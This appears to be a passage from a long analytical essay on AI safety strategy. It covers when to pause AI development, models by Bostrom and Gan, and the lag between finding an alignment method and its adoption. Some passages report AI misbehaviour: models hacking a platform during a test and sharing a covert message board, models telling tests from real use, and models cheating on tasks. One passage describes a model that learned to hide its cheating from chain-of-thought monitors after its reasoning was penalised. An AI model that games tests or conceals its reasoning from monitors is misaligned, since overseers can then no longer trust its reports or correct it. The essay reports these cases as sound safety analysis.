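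Christiano also thinks that faster progress later partly offsets early slowdowns. Without RLHF, in his view, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster when they realised their mistake. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk, so he would rather have the extra time later.

The AI safety company Conjecture replies in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that small early advances compound. Progress often looks exponential for a long time, and Conjecture argues that a slight increase at the start can make the first lethal AGI arrive much sooner.

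The mathematics does not support this for an ordinary exponential. If capability doubles every D years, an advance that multiplies it by m brings any later threshold forward by

$$D \log_2 m$$

years, whenever the advance happens. With a doubling time of one year, a 10 percent improvement saves 50 days if it comes today and 50 days if it comes in four years. Critics in the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* made this point, and noted that the "small" advance in Conjecture's graph was equal to a third or more of the time left.

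Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration, and gave the example of an extra $2 billion of investment, which would grow to $12.4 billion after ten years of compounding at 20 percent a year. But if all other investment grew at the same rate, the extra money would remain the same share of the total.

Conjecture's case is stronger if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that growth would become infinite at a definite date. A 10 percent improvement made ten years before that date brings it forward by 11 months, but one made a year before brings it forward by only 33 days. Even here, the time saved equals the time everyone else would have needed to make the same improvement, so that time is what needs to be estimated, with nothing added for compounding.

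An early advance can do more damage if it makes other people work harder. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. Conjecture says the technique made models more impressive and attracted investment sooner once it became widely known. A critic replied that the idea had come up many times inside AI labs and that its slow spread had almost no effect on timelines. Neither Conjecture nor the critic measured the effect.

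The most useful comment in the discussion gives a numerical example supporting Christiano's side. Making AI look a year more advanced now might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because progress would be slower later. If a later year is worth twice as much to safety as a present one, losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even.

In the invented field, whether an acceleration helps depends on why the field grows as well as on how the danger date changes. Suppose the first year of AI progress happens at once and the last stage takes half a year longer, so the danger date comes after 4.5 years instead of five. If the field grows with the calendar, it loses the second half of year five, about 1,220 researcher-years. If it grows with AI progress, it loses a year with 1,000 researchers but gains half a year with 2,440, a net gain of about 220 researcher-years.

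A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, reported in the same discussion that large advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to change the later percentage rate of progress. This is weak evidence against Christiano's view that faster progress now means slower progress later, because the work was unpublished, the dataset was small, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics.

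The two sides disagreed less in practice than their argument suggests. The commenter who gave the break-even estimate thought faster progress probably became harmful around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change at around GPT-2. By 2023, both thought further acceleration was probably bad. The commenter admitted that this view might look wrong in retrospect if really good safety work turned out to need stronger models than existed then.

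### Bostrom's model of a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models when to launch AGI and incorporates the idea that late research is more productive. He compares the risk of launching with the deaths and lost benefits of waiting, and counts only the interests of people now alive. A simpler version of the model has a steady rate of safety progress. In the multiphase version, the rate changes once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it at scale.

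If launching today would carry a risk p₀, then the risk at a later time t is

$$p(t) = p_0 \prod_i (1 - g_i)^{t_i}$$

where gᵢ is the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes in phase i, and tᵢ is the number of years spent in that phase. Before AGI exists, safety work removes 5 or 10 percent a year, depending on the scenario. When researchers get the actual system, they work at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years and 25 percent for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent after that.

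These assumed rates make the early part of the pause extremely valuable. The first 3.6 months with the real system remove 30 percent of the risk. Before AGI exists, when the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the same reduction would take almost three and a half years.

The best pauses in the scenarios with the 10 percent rate, as given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are:

| Years until AGI exists | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
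| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The initial risk is the risk of launching today, so less of it remains if AGI takes longer to arrive. Many of the pauses in the table are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because that is when Bostrom assumes safety progress slows down. Different phase lengths would have given different pauses, so the table isn't much evidence for how long a real pause should be.

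The optimal pause in this model can also end long before alignment is solved by the standard of a deadline model. In the scenario with AGI in five years and an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives a remaining risk of about 15 percent after the optimal pause of 1.3 years. Reducing the risk to 10 percent would take a pause of about 5.4 years, and reducing it to 1 percent about 116 years. Launching at 15 percent is optimal in the model because Bostrom gives so much weight to what living people lose by waiting.

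If developers could also reach AGI sooner, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the same scenario, the best policy is to launch about 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed, at a risk of about 20 percent. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Delaying launch once AGI is reached makes sense because of the assumed burst of safety progress, and someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe could accept it. The case for reaching AGI sooner depends heavily on how much is lost by waiting. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and doesn't consider whether the world's population would consent to the gamble.

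The model also assumes that developers can keep a dangerous system for months or years without losing control of it. In a deadline model, the danger date may be the day the system first runs, so a pause before deployment could come too late. Recent incidents also cast doubt on developers' control. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training.

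Bostrom improves on a fixed pause by adding safety tests. In his model, developers initially consider seven risk levels from 1 to 99 percent equally likely, and they run a test each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. At the first test, about ten weeks into the pause, the average risk is 40 percent. Passing lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and failing raises it to about 64 percent, so developers should wait longer after a failure than after a pass. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

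He also lists many ways a real pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards. A ban could drive AI development into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

These side effects also depend on who pauses. A leading developer can pause alone with relatively few of them, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. A lead that short might be enough for the 3.6-month pauses in the table. For the 1.3-year pauses, competitors would have to stop too, probably through government action or an international agreement. These allow longer pauses but carry more of the risks on his list.

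### Slowing down when AI can automate AI research

Grace records a common argument against slowing down now, which is that if safety work is best done just before dangerous AI, developers should get as close to it as they can and then stop. The most promising time to stop may be when AI can do all safety-relevant work but is not yet far beyond human level.

Some safety researchers expect AI to go from automating AI research to being vastly superhuman in less than a year, possibly in less than four months. By default, people might therefore have only a few months to use automated safety researchers before having to trust much stronger systems. One advocate of a pause guesses that about 7 percent of the effort would go to safety in those months. A two-year pause with 70 percent of the effort on safety would give safety research about ten times as long and ten times the share of effort, or roughly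 a hundred times as much labour. The advocate guesses this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or perhaps a third.

A hundred times as much labour probably won't produce a hundred times as much progress, because some steps must be done in sequence. But the pause also allows ten times as long for those steps, which adding AI workers could not do. An early pause of the same length would also add time, but without the automated workers.

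Timing also affects how long the pause has to be. In the earlier example, where automation shrinks the gap, a four-month pause after automation would do as much good as a three-year pause before it, if people could trust the automated safety researchers.

The proposal stops only general increases in capability. Companies could keep deploying their existing AIs, and perhaps make them cheaper and faster. No pause would be needed if the step from automated research to vastly superhuman AI would take more than about two and a half years anyway.

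A sceptic of pauses objects that safety research depends on feedback from new technology and its real-world use, which a pause would interrupt. The reply is that very fast progress interrupts it too, because researchers have no time to learn from one generation of AI before the next arrives. This reply seems right if the transition takes months. If it takes many years, the objection is much stronger and the case for a pause at this point is weaker.

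### Signs that a late pause is being planned too late

If a late pause should begin at time T, and the laws, inspections and agreements it requires take P years to put in place, work on them has to start by T − P. Several signs suggest that this date may already have passed.

One obstacle to a delay is that, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out, no US statute explicitly covers frontier training runs or limits on capabilities. The government would probably have to rely on laws written for emergencies or defence production, and the commenter notes that the Supreme Court has already refused to let the president use one of these, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to impose peacetime tariffs. This is a reader's analysis, not an authoritative legal opinion, but a government that doesn't work out its legal powers until the month it needs them could easily lose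 that month to court challenges.

The United States and China also have no agreement to pause, and no way to check that the other side is keeping to one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the two sides don't trust each other. If, for illustration, a verification system took two years to build from December 2026, the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts for TED-AI imply at least a 35 percent chance that it would be finished too late, unless people slow development before then.

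Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. A plan that depends on governments reacting within weeks of a warning needs them to have agreed in advance what counts as a warning and how they will respond. Slow detection is just as dangerous, because if a company can miss a serious problem in its own training for months, it could use up all of Bostrom's most productive 3.6 months before noticing that they had begun.

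The risk of missing a late pause can outweigh its advantages. In the invented field that stops growing during a pause, a late pause adds 2.4 times as much research as an early one. Someone who could arrange only one should still choose the early pause if the chance of missing the late one is above 59 percent. If the field keeps growing during a pause and the delay lasts, the two pauses add the same amount of research, so any chance of missing the late one makes the early one better.

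## Allowing for the lag between finding a solution and using it

An alignment method does nothing to a dangerous system that a developer trains without it. The *deployment lag*, L, is the time between finding a solution and its use in every system that could cross the threshold. Success therefore requires

$$A + L < C$$

If L is the lag between finding the solution and using it, the chance of failure becomes P(G + L > 0), where G is the date the solution is found minus the date dangerous AI arrives. A lag of one year therefore raises the chance of failure as much as finding the solution a year later.

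In the running example, where the expected gap and its standard deviation are both three years, a one-year lag raises the chance of failure from 84.1 to 90.9 percent. Removing the lag would lower that chance by 6.7 percentage points, exactly as much as keeping the lag and delaying dangerous AI by one year. If safety research were instead expected to finish three years early, the lag would have a larger effect, raising the chance of failure from 15.9 to 25.2 percent.

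The method has to be in place before a dangerous system first runs, which may be well before its public release. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic has added a 24-hour alignment review before it lets staff use a new model widely.

### What the lag consists of

Somebody has to establish that the method works, other developers have to learn how to use it, and each of them has to build it into training. If establishing that it works takes r years, and developer i then needs tᵢ years to obtain the method and bᵢ years to build it in, the lag is

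$$L = r + \max_i\,(t_i + b_i)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognizing the solution takes four months, and that the last developer then needs three months to get the details and five to retrain its models. The lag is a year, even if the inventor was ready after six months.

Recognition may be slowest for the systems that matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. However, if the standard for a solution already requires convincing experts, the solution date includes the time that takes, and an analyst should leave r out.

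Companies also have reasons not to share a method. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that safer models are often more useful, so a company may want to keep to itself a technique that reliably reduces reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If regulation tightens, a company that can show compliance before its rivals may also gain market share. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that writing a paper takes work.

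How long building takes depends on which stage of a model's development the method changes. A company can add a filter to a finished model fairly quickly, but it has to wait for the next model to use a method that changes pretraining. If the company starts a new pretraining run every six months (also invented) and the method arrives at a random time, the average wait is three months before the company can start using it.

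### Why the slowest developer sets the lag

One unaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, so the lag that matters is the slowest developer's rather than the average. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of adopting the method within a year, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 73 percent with three developers and 53 percent with six.

The simple condition is too strict in one respect, because it asks every developer to be ready by the time the *first* one could cross the threshold. A developer that is far behind in capabilities has longer. If Lᵢ is developer i's own lag and Cᵢ the date at which it could cross, failure follows when A + Lᵢ > Cᵢ for any developer. In this invented example, researchers find the solution at the start of 2030:

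| Developer | Lag (years) | Method in use | Could cross the threshold | Years to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 0.25 | 2030.25 | 2031.0 | +0.75 |
| Close rival | 1.5 | 2031.5 | 2031.25 | −0.25 |
| Distant follower | 3.0 | 2033.0 | 2033.5 | +0.5 |

The distant follower has the longest lag but adopts the method in time. The close rival causes the catastrophe, so helping either of the others move faster would not prevent it. Getting the rival to adopt the method a little over three months sooner would prevent it, as would delaying the rival's capabilities by that long.

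The leader's lag might be the only one that matters if the first aligned system were powerful enough to protect everyone from later ones, but a company with that much power would itself be a danger.

### How long adoption has taken

Three well-known safety methods give a rough idea of real lags.

| Method | First paper | First wide use by its inventor | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback (RLHF) | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
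| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |

The RLHF figure depends heavily on the starting date. In the 2017 paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. In September 2020, OpenAI showed that it worked well for summarising text, and 16 months later the company made RLHF-trained models the default for its paying developers. Meta released its Llama 2 chat models, also trained with RLHF, 18 months after that, in July 2023. Meta's release came almost three years after the summarising result, and more than half of that time passed after OpenAI had adopted the method.

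In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic published the method three months before releasing Claude, the chatbot it trained that way. Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* describes the stricter safeguards, including these classifiers, that Anthropic imposed on Claude Opus 4.

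In the running example, a lag of four months gives a failure chance of 86.7 percent and a lag of three years gives 97.7 percent, so it matters a good deal which case is the better guide. The short lags are probably too optimistic. They cover only adoption by the inventor, and they start at publication, when the company may already have been using the method for months. All three methods also had commercial benefits. RLHF and constitutional AI made chatbots more pleasant to use, and the classifiers made it easier for Anthropic to release a stronger model under its own rules. A method that made models slower or less capable would lack that incentive. A list of adopted methods also leaves out those that nobody adopted, whose lags never ended. But companies that believed a catastrophe was near might move much faster than they did for a chatbot.

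### Whether companies use research from outside

If outsiders find the method, even the leading developer has to get it from them, and some safety researchers think work outside the companies has done more for safety than work inside them.

The evidence on how often AI companies adopt outside safety research is indirect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups, and noted that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. But a company can use a paper it didn't help write, so co-authorship doesn't measure adoption.

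Joint projects can shorten this part of the lag. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) presents a method for measuring which training pressures make a model's bad traits more common. Four of its seven authors work at Apollo, an outside safety group, and the other three work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The co-authors at the AI companies already understand the method, though that doesn't commit their employers to using it.

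Developers' models can differ enormously at the same time. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested how often 20 models cheat on everyday tasks. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* gives a rate of 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, likewise reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The comparison doesn't show whether Google lacked a method, chose not to use it or used it badly, and Flash models are Google's cheaper line. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the best developer's results as typical of the industry.

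### When a known practice fails in execution

A developer can know a method, intend to use it and still apply it incorrectly. Many safety researchers want to monitor AI systems by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that a monitor that read this reasoning was very good at catching a model that cheated on programming tests. In March 2025 it advised developers not to penalise models for what they write in their chain of thought, because a model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

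Google follows the same practice, but in October 2026 it described a training run in which a penalty for cheating had been applied to the written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on the model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the full report. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. During training, words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

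If the signs of cheating in the solutions track its true amount, silent cheating became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake in models it released. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the training signal in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller error of the same type. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on reading the reasoning, so the company may take more care over measures it considers central.

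These incidents suggest that an analyst should count the lag until the practice works in the systems that need it, not just until a company announces a policy. The lag includes the time needed to find and repair mistakes. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their development to AIs.

### When cutting the lag is the cheapest option

Some of these mistakes would have taken very little work to catch. Redwood Research guesses that noticing Anthropic's error would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Checking 100 random samples would almost certainly have found a fault that affects 8 percent of them, because the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would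 have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it.

In the hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, gaining one week through extra research takes 1,000 person-weeks. A check that shortens the lag by a week and takes two person-weeks gains the same time with 1/500 of the work. Opportunities like this are most likely when developers want to use the method but poor organisation is delaying them.

Much of the preparation can also happen before anyone knows what the solution is. Companies can agree on how to share methods, set aside computing power for retraining and practise auditing their training runs. This work can go on alongside the research, so it saves time even when the research is a long series of steps that more researchers would not speed up.

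Cutting the lag has a further advantage over delay if the solution date depends on the danger date. In the running example, with a dependence share of 0.5 and a one-year lag, a year of delay is worth only 3.0 points, while removing the lag is still worth 6.7.

Automation makes the lag more important. In the earlier example where AI speeds up both fields tenfold, the solution comes 0.3 years late, and a four-month lag would more than double that delay. AI could also shorten the lag by testing and building methods faster, but companies would have to use it for that work. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but said it would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep the risk low.

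Shortening the lag by testing less can easily backfire. Suppose that skipping three months of testing cuts the lag in the running example from 12 months to nine, but creates some risk that developers adopt a faulty method and find out too late. Skipping the tests raises the chance of success only if that risk is below about 14 percent. If safety research were likely to finish three years early, the limit would be about 3 percent, because the chance of success would already be higher and there would be more to lose.

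The possible gain is also limited, since removing a one-year lag saves at most one year. The last few months may be the hardest to remove, because they may depend on a developer that does not believe in the danger or does not want the burden of adopting the method. Persuasion and free technical help might not be enough, and forcing that developer to adopt the method would take laws or agreements that are slow to arrange. A government that could force adoption could probably also order the developer to wait, so in this case cutting the lag may be no easier than delaying dangerous AI.

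## Allowing for safety research that may be unproductive

Delay lowers the risk only if safety researchers can use the extra time to develop protections. Gan, an economist, models what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive their research will be. The model is also a good test of which conclusions depend on assuming a single threshold, because in it danger builds up month by month.

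### How the model works

The model starts at the Automated Coder and ends at TED-AI, which arrives 18 months later if development proceeds at full speed. A lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab allocates 45 percent of it to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Its pace depends on how much computing power is used for capability research and on how capable the lab's models already are, since they help with the research. Progress is slow for the first year and very fast at the end, so F goes from 0.5 to 1 in only about three months.

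Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model. Each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the danger. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of the lab's computing power that goes to safety research. Moving all of the lab's computing power into safety research multiplies that share by 20 but makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.7 times as fast.

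The hazard per month is

$$\lambda = \left[h_{\text{state}}(F) + h_{\text{step}}(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term is the state hazard, the danger of operating a model, and the second is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. If the total hazard over the period is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

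A lab that slows down takes the same steps but spends more months with each model. If S did not grow in the extra months, a steady slowdown would leave the danger from advancing unchanged and increase the danger from operating.

### The shortest time in which research could succeed

One of the regulator's two promises in the model is to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. A hazard that stayed at this ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so the promise doesn't guarantee safety.

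The other promise, which Gan calls a "deadline", limits how long AI can be delayed. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival might otherwise overtake. Regulators break this promise by holding AI back too long, whereas alignment researchers miss an ordinary deadline by finishing too late.

Keeping both promises takes a minimum amount of learning. Just before TED-AI arrives, the danger from operating the lab's best model must already be below the ceiling, c:

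$$h_{\text{state}}(1)\,e^{-S} \le c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S \ge \ln\frac{h_{\text{state}}(1)}{c}$$

Without any safety knowledge, that danger would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore needs S to reach ln 57 ≈ 4.05, enough to halve the danger about 5.8 times.

Let a be the productivity of safety research relative to the value that Gan fits to the scenario. With all computing power in safety research, S grows by about 0.236a a month, so the time needed is at least

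$$T \ge \frac{4.05}{0.236\,a} \approx \frac{17.2}{a}\ \text{months}$$

At the fitted productivity, one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The lab has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the cap allows. If productivity is below about 57% (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no rule can satisfy both promises. At half the fitted value, for example, the learning alone would take about 34 months.

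Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because a lab with all its computing power in safety research would never build the next model.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan proposes a learn-then-replay policy that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the lab stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety. By the end of the year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven-eighths stay in safety research, and every level of capability arrives exactly 12 months late.

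Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that productivity, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78, totaling 4.74. The policy needs more than 4.05 because the lab is still advancing at full pace when TED-AI arrives. The danger from advancing is then as large as the danger from operating, so the danger must be halved one more time. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, it is an open question whether another policy would work.

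When research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity, so the comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit. At the lower productivity, the same equations give a full-speed risk of about 88 percent. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2 percent.

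Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is this small only because AI services are worth far more in the later years. Few companies could go 30 months without revenue, but the model doesn't include a company's finances.

A regulator who could rule out safety productivity below the fitted value could choose another version, with 7.5 months of learning and some computing power for customers throughout the development that follows. This version would give up 4.1 percent of five-year services and leave a risk of 8 percent at the fitted productivity. Good evidence about safety productivity could therefore reduce the services lost to keeping the two promises by about two-thirds.

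Learn-then-replay also depends on whether the methods researchers develop on the weakest model still work on the strongest. If half of the knowledge stopped working along the way, the policy would need productivity slightly above the fitted value. Anyone who thinks we can learn little about superintelligence from alignment research on today's models should expect an even larger loss.

### Where the numbers come from

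The scenario's 18 months and 75 percent risk at full speed are judgments taken from the AI Futures Project. The project also puts the risk at about 40 percent if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. It assumes three leading companies and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The project offers the takeoff and risk figures only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

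Gan assumes nearly everything else, including the growth of computing power, how it is divided at full speed, and the square-root rule for safety research. Gan also assumes that the danger comes equally from operating and advancing, and that three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the second half of the capability range.

The fitted productivity combines the two sources. Gan treats the assessors' regime as a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual 5 percent share and computing power not growing. For this pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The 8.3 percent figure follows from the project's guess and Gan's interpretation of the regime, and no experiment supports it.

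This estimate of research productivity may well be too high, because the AI Futures Project expects its regime to reduce risk partly by other means, such as getting companies to withdraw misaligned models and use safer designs. Suppose those measures alone would lower the risk from 75 to 60 percent. Research would then have to account only for the fall from 60 to 40 percent, and the estimate of its productivity would be about 40 percent lower.

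The 0.57 and 0.69 are less sensitive to the assumed risk at full speed. Gan gets the same two numbers when that risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, which keeps the required reduction at 57-fold. Someone who expected a 10 percent risk and kept the original ceiling would find it much easier to meet.

### When a month of waiting lowers the risk

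A pause gives researchers time to protect against later models, but the lab has to keep operating its current model in the meantime. Suppose that after a short pause the lab follows the same path it would have followed anyway. The pause then lowers the risk if

$$m\,H_{\text{ahead}} > w$$

where m is how much S grows in a month of waiting, H_ahead is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. (Damon Binder proposed a similar condition in 2021 for deciding when to deploy AGI.)

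Dividing w by H_ahead gives the lowest productivity at which waiting helps. The table applies Gan's equations at several dates, with the full-speed risk held at 75 percent and safety research at its usual share:

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Hazard of waiting, per month | Productivity needed, relative to the fitted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 2% |
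| 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 4% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 17% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 57% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 321% |

At the start, a pause is worthwhile even if research is only a fiftieth as productive as the fitted value, because the first model is not very dangerous and almost all the hazard comes later. By month 17 the lab has a very dangerous model, and waiting would help only if research were more than three times as productive as the fitted value. At the fitted value, waiting adds risk from month 15.9, or from month 16.7 if the lab moves its computing power from capabilities to safety during the pause.

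Gan's main scenario favours early pauses more strongly than it should, because it leaves out the help that smarter AIs can give to alignment research. That help is part of why the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late. In Gan's scenario, TED-AI makes capability research ten times as fast as the Automated Coder does with the same computing power, but gives safety research no help. This is too pessimistic, given how well AI agents already do on alignment problems with a clear score.

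Gan also tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. With that change alone, the best time for a one-year pause is still the start. It moves to month 9.2 only if half of early safety knowledge is also lost as capability rises. In that case, pausing at month 9.2 lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at the start, so pausing too early is only slightly worse. A larger gain from AI researchers could change this.

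### Rules that help or harm when research is weak

Gan compares several rules for a regulator who must choose one before learning how productive safety research is. None of the rules delays any level of capability by more than a year. The figures show how many percentage points each rule takes off the risk of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. A negative figure means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

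| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half | A quarter | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year pause, with the freed computing power going to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 | 4.9 |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 | −5.4 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, with no delay | 29.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 | −16.8 |
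| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 | – |

The last two rules do badly because they slow the lab mainly towards the end, when its models are already dangerous. If research is weak, the lab spends months running those models and learns little. The minimum shares spread the delay over the whole period and move more computing power into safety from the start, so they do harm only if research is almost useless.

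A fixed ceiling can also delay development far longer than planned. One that causes a 12-month delay at the fitted productivity causes a 25-month delay at half that productivity and a 52-month delay at a quarter. If rules instead fix shares of computing power, the delay is known in advance, and the uncertainty about research affects only the risk.

The pause lowers the risk slightly even if research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits. The lab then passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time operating models at those levels. If research achieves nothing, a one-year pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8 but raises it if it starts later.

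That benefit depends on the doubtful assumption that a step in capability is no more dangerous when a lab takes it quickly. If a rushed step is more dangerous, the fast progress after a pause could add risk, so choosing a pause for the sake of those 4.9 points would be unwise.

Safety acceleration has an advantage over delay if the research turns out to be useless. More research at customers' expense then wastes money without changing the danger, provided that it doesn't also advance capabilities, whereas a badly timed delay can make catastrophe more likely. But an early pause still does more good than acceleration alone at every productivity in the table, so this advantage is a reason to avoid late delays, not all delays.

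### Which conclusions of a deadline model survive

Gan's scenario becomes a deadline model if the ceiling is treated as the standard for a solution. With 5 percent of computing power, safety research at the fitted productivity would take 47 months to reach the required 4.05. TED-AI arrives in month 18, so the gap is 29 months. A one-year delay would reduce the gap to 17 months, which would achieve nothing in a deadline model. In Gan's model, knowledge well short of the standard still removes most of the danger, and a one-year delay at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan fitted the productivity to that judgment about the risk.

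When risk accumulates, another year can be valuable even if it does not close the gap. Someone who is sure that alignment research will finish late can therefore still have good reason to want one.

A year of delay reduces risk about as much as a year of safety acceleration only while waiting is fairly safe. Suppose researchers gained a year's worth of extra knowledge without any delay. By Gan's equations, this would lower the risk to 39 percent if it happened at the start, compared with 40 percent after a year's pause. If it happened in month 15, it would lower the risk to 51 percent, while a year's pause would lower it only to 67 percent, because the lab would spend that year operating a dangerous model. This added risk cancels about two-thirds of the pause's benefit.

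Extra time is still worth most when the outcome is in doubt, though the effect is weaker than in a deadline model. Leaving out the small danger of waiting at the start, a short pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by an amount proportional to

$$H\,e^{-H}$$

which is largest when H = 1, a risk of 63 percent. At the fitted productivity, a month is then worth about 3.2 percentage points. It is worth 1.9 points if the risk is 25 percent and 0.4 if the risk is 99 percent.

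The two models place the danger in opposite periods. Gan counts it only until TED-AI arrives, assuming that a TED-AI still under control could help to align its successors, whereas in a deadline model with TED-AI as its threshold, the danger starts only at that point. If operating TED-AI remained dangerous after its arrival, late delay would look much better, because knowledge researchers gained at the last moment would protect everyone for years. At the fitted productivity, the ceiling would then lower the risk by 52.3 points instead of 10.5. Someone who believes in a sharp threshold at TED-AI should therefore give little weight to the results against late delay in Gan's model.

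One of Gan's later papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), strengthens the case for acceleration. In it, a lab takes computing power from customers and spends more of it on safety early in the period. This lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without postponing any level of capability, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. On the same budget, the best tested rule that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. With a larger budget, slowing capability research becomes more attractive, because each further cut in customers' computing power hurts them more.

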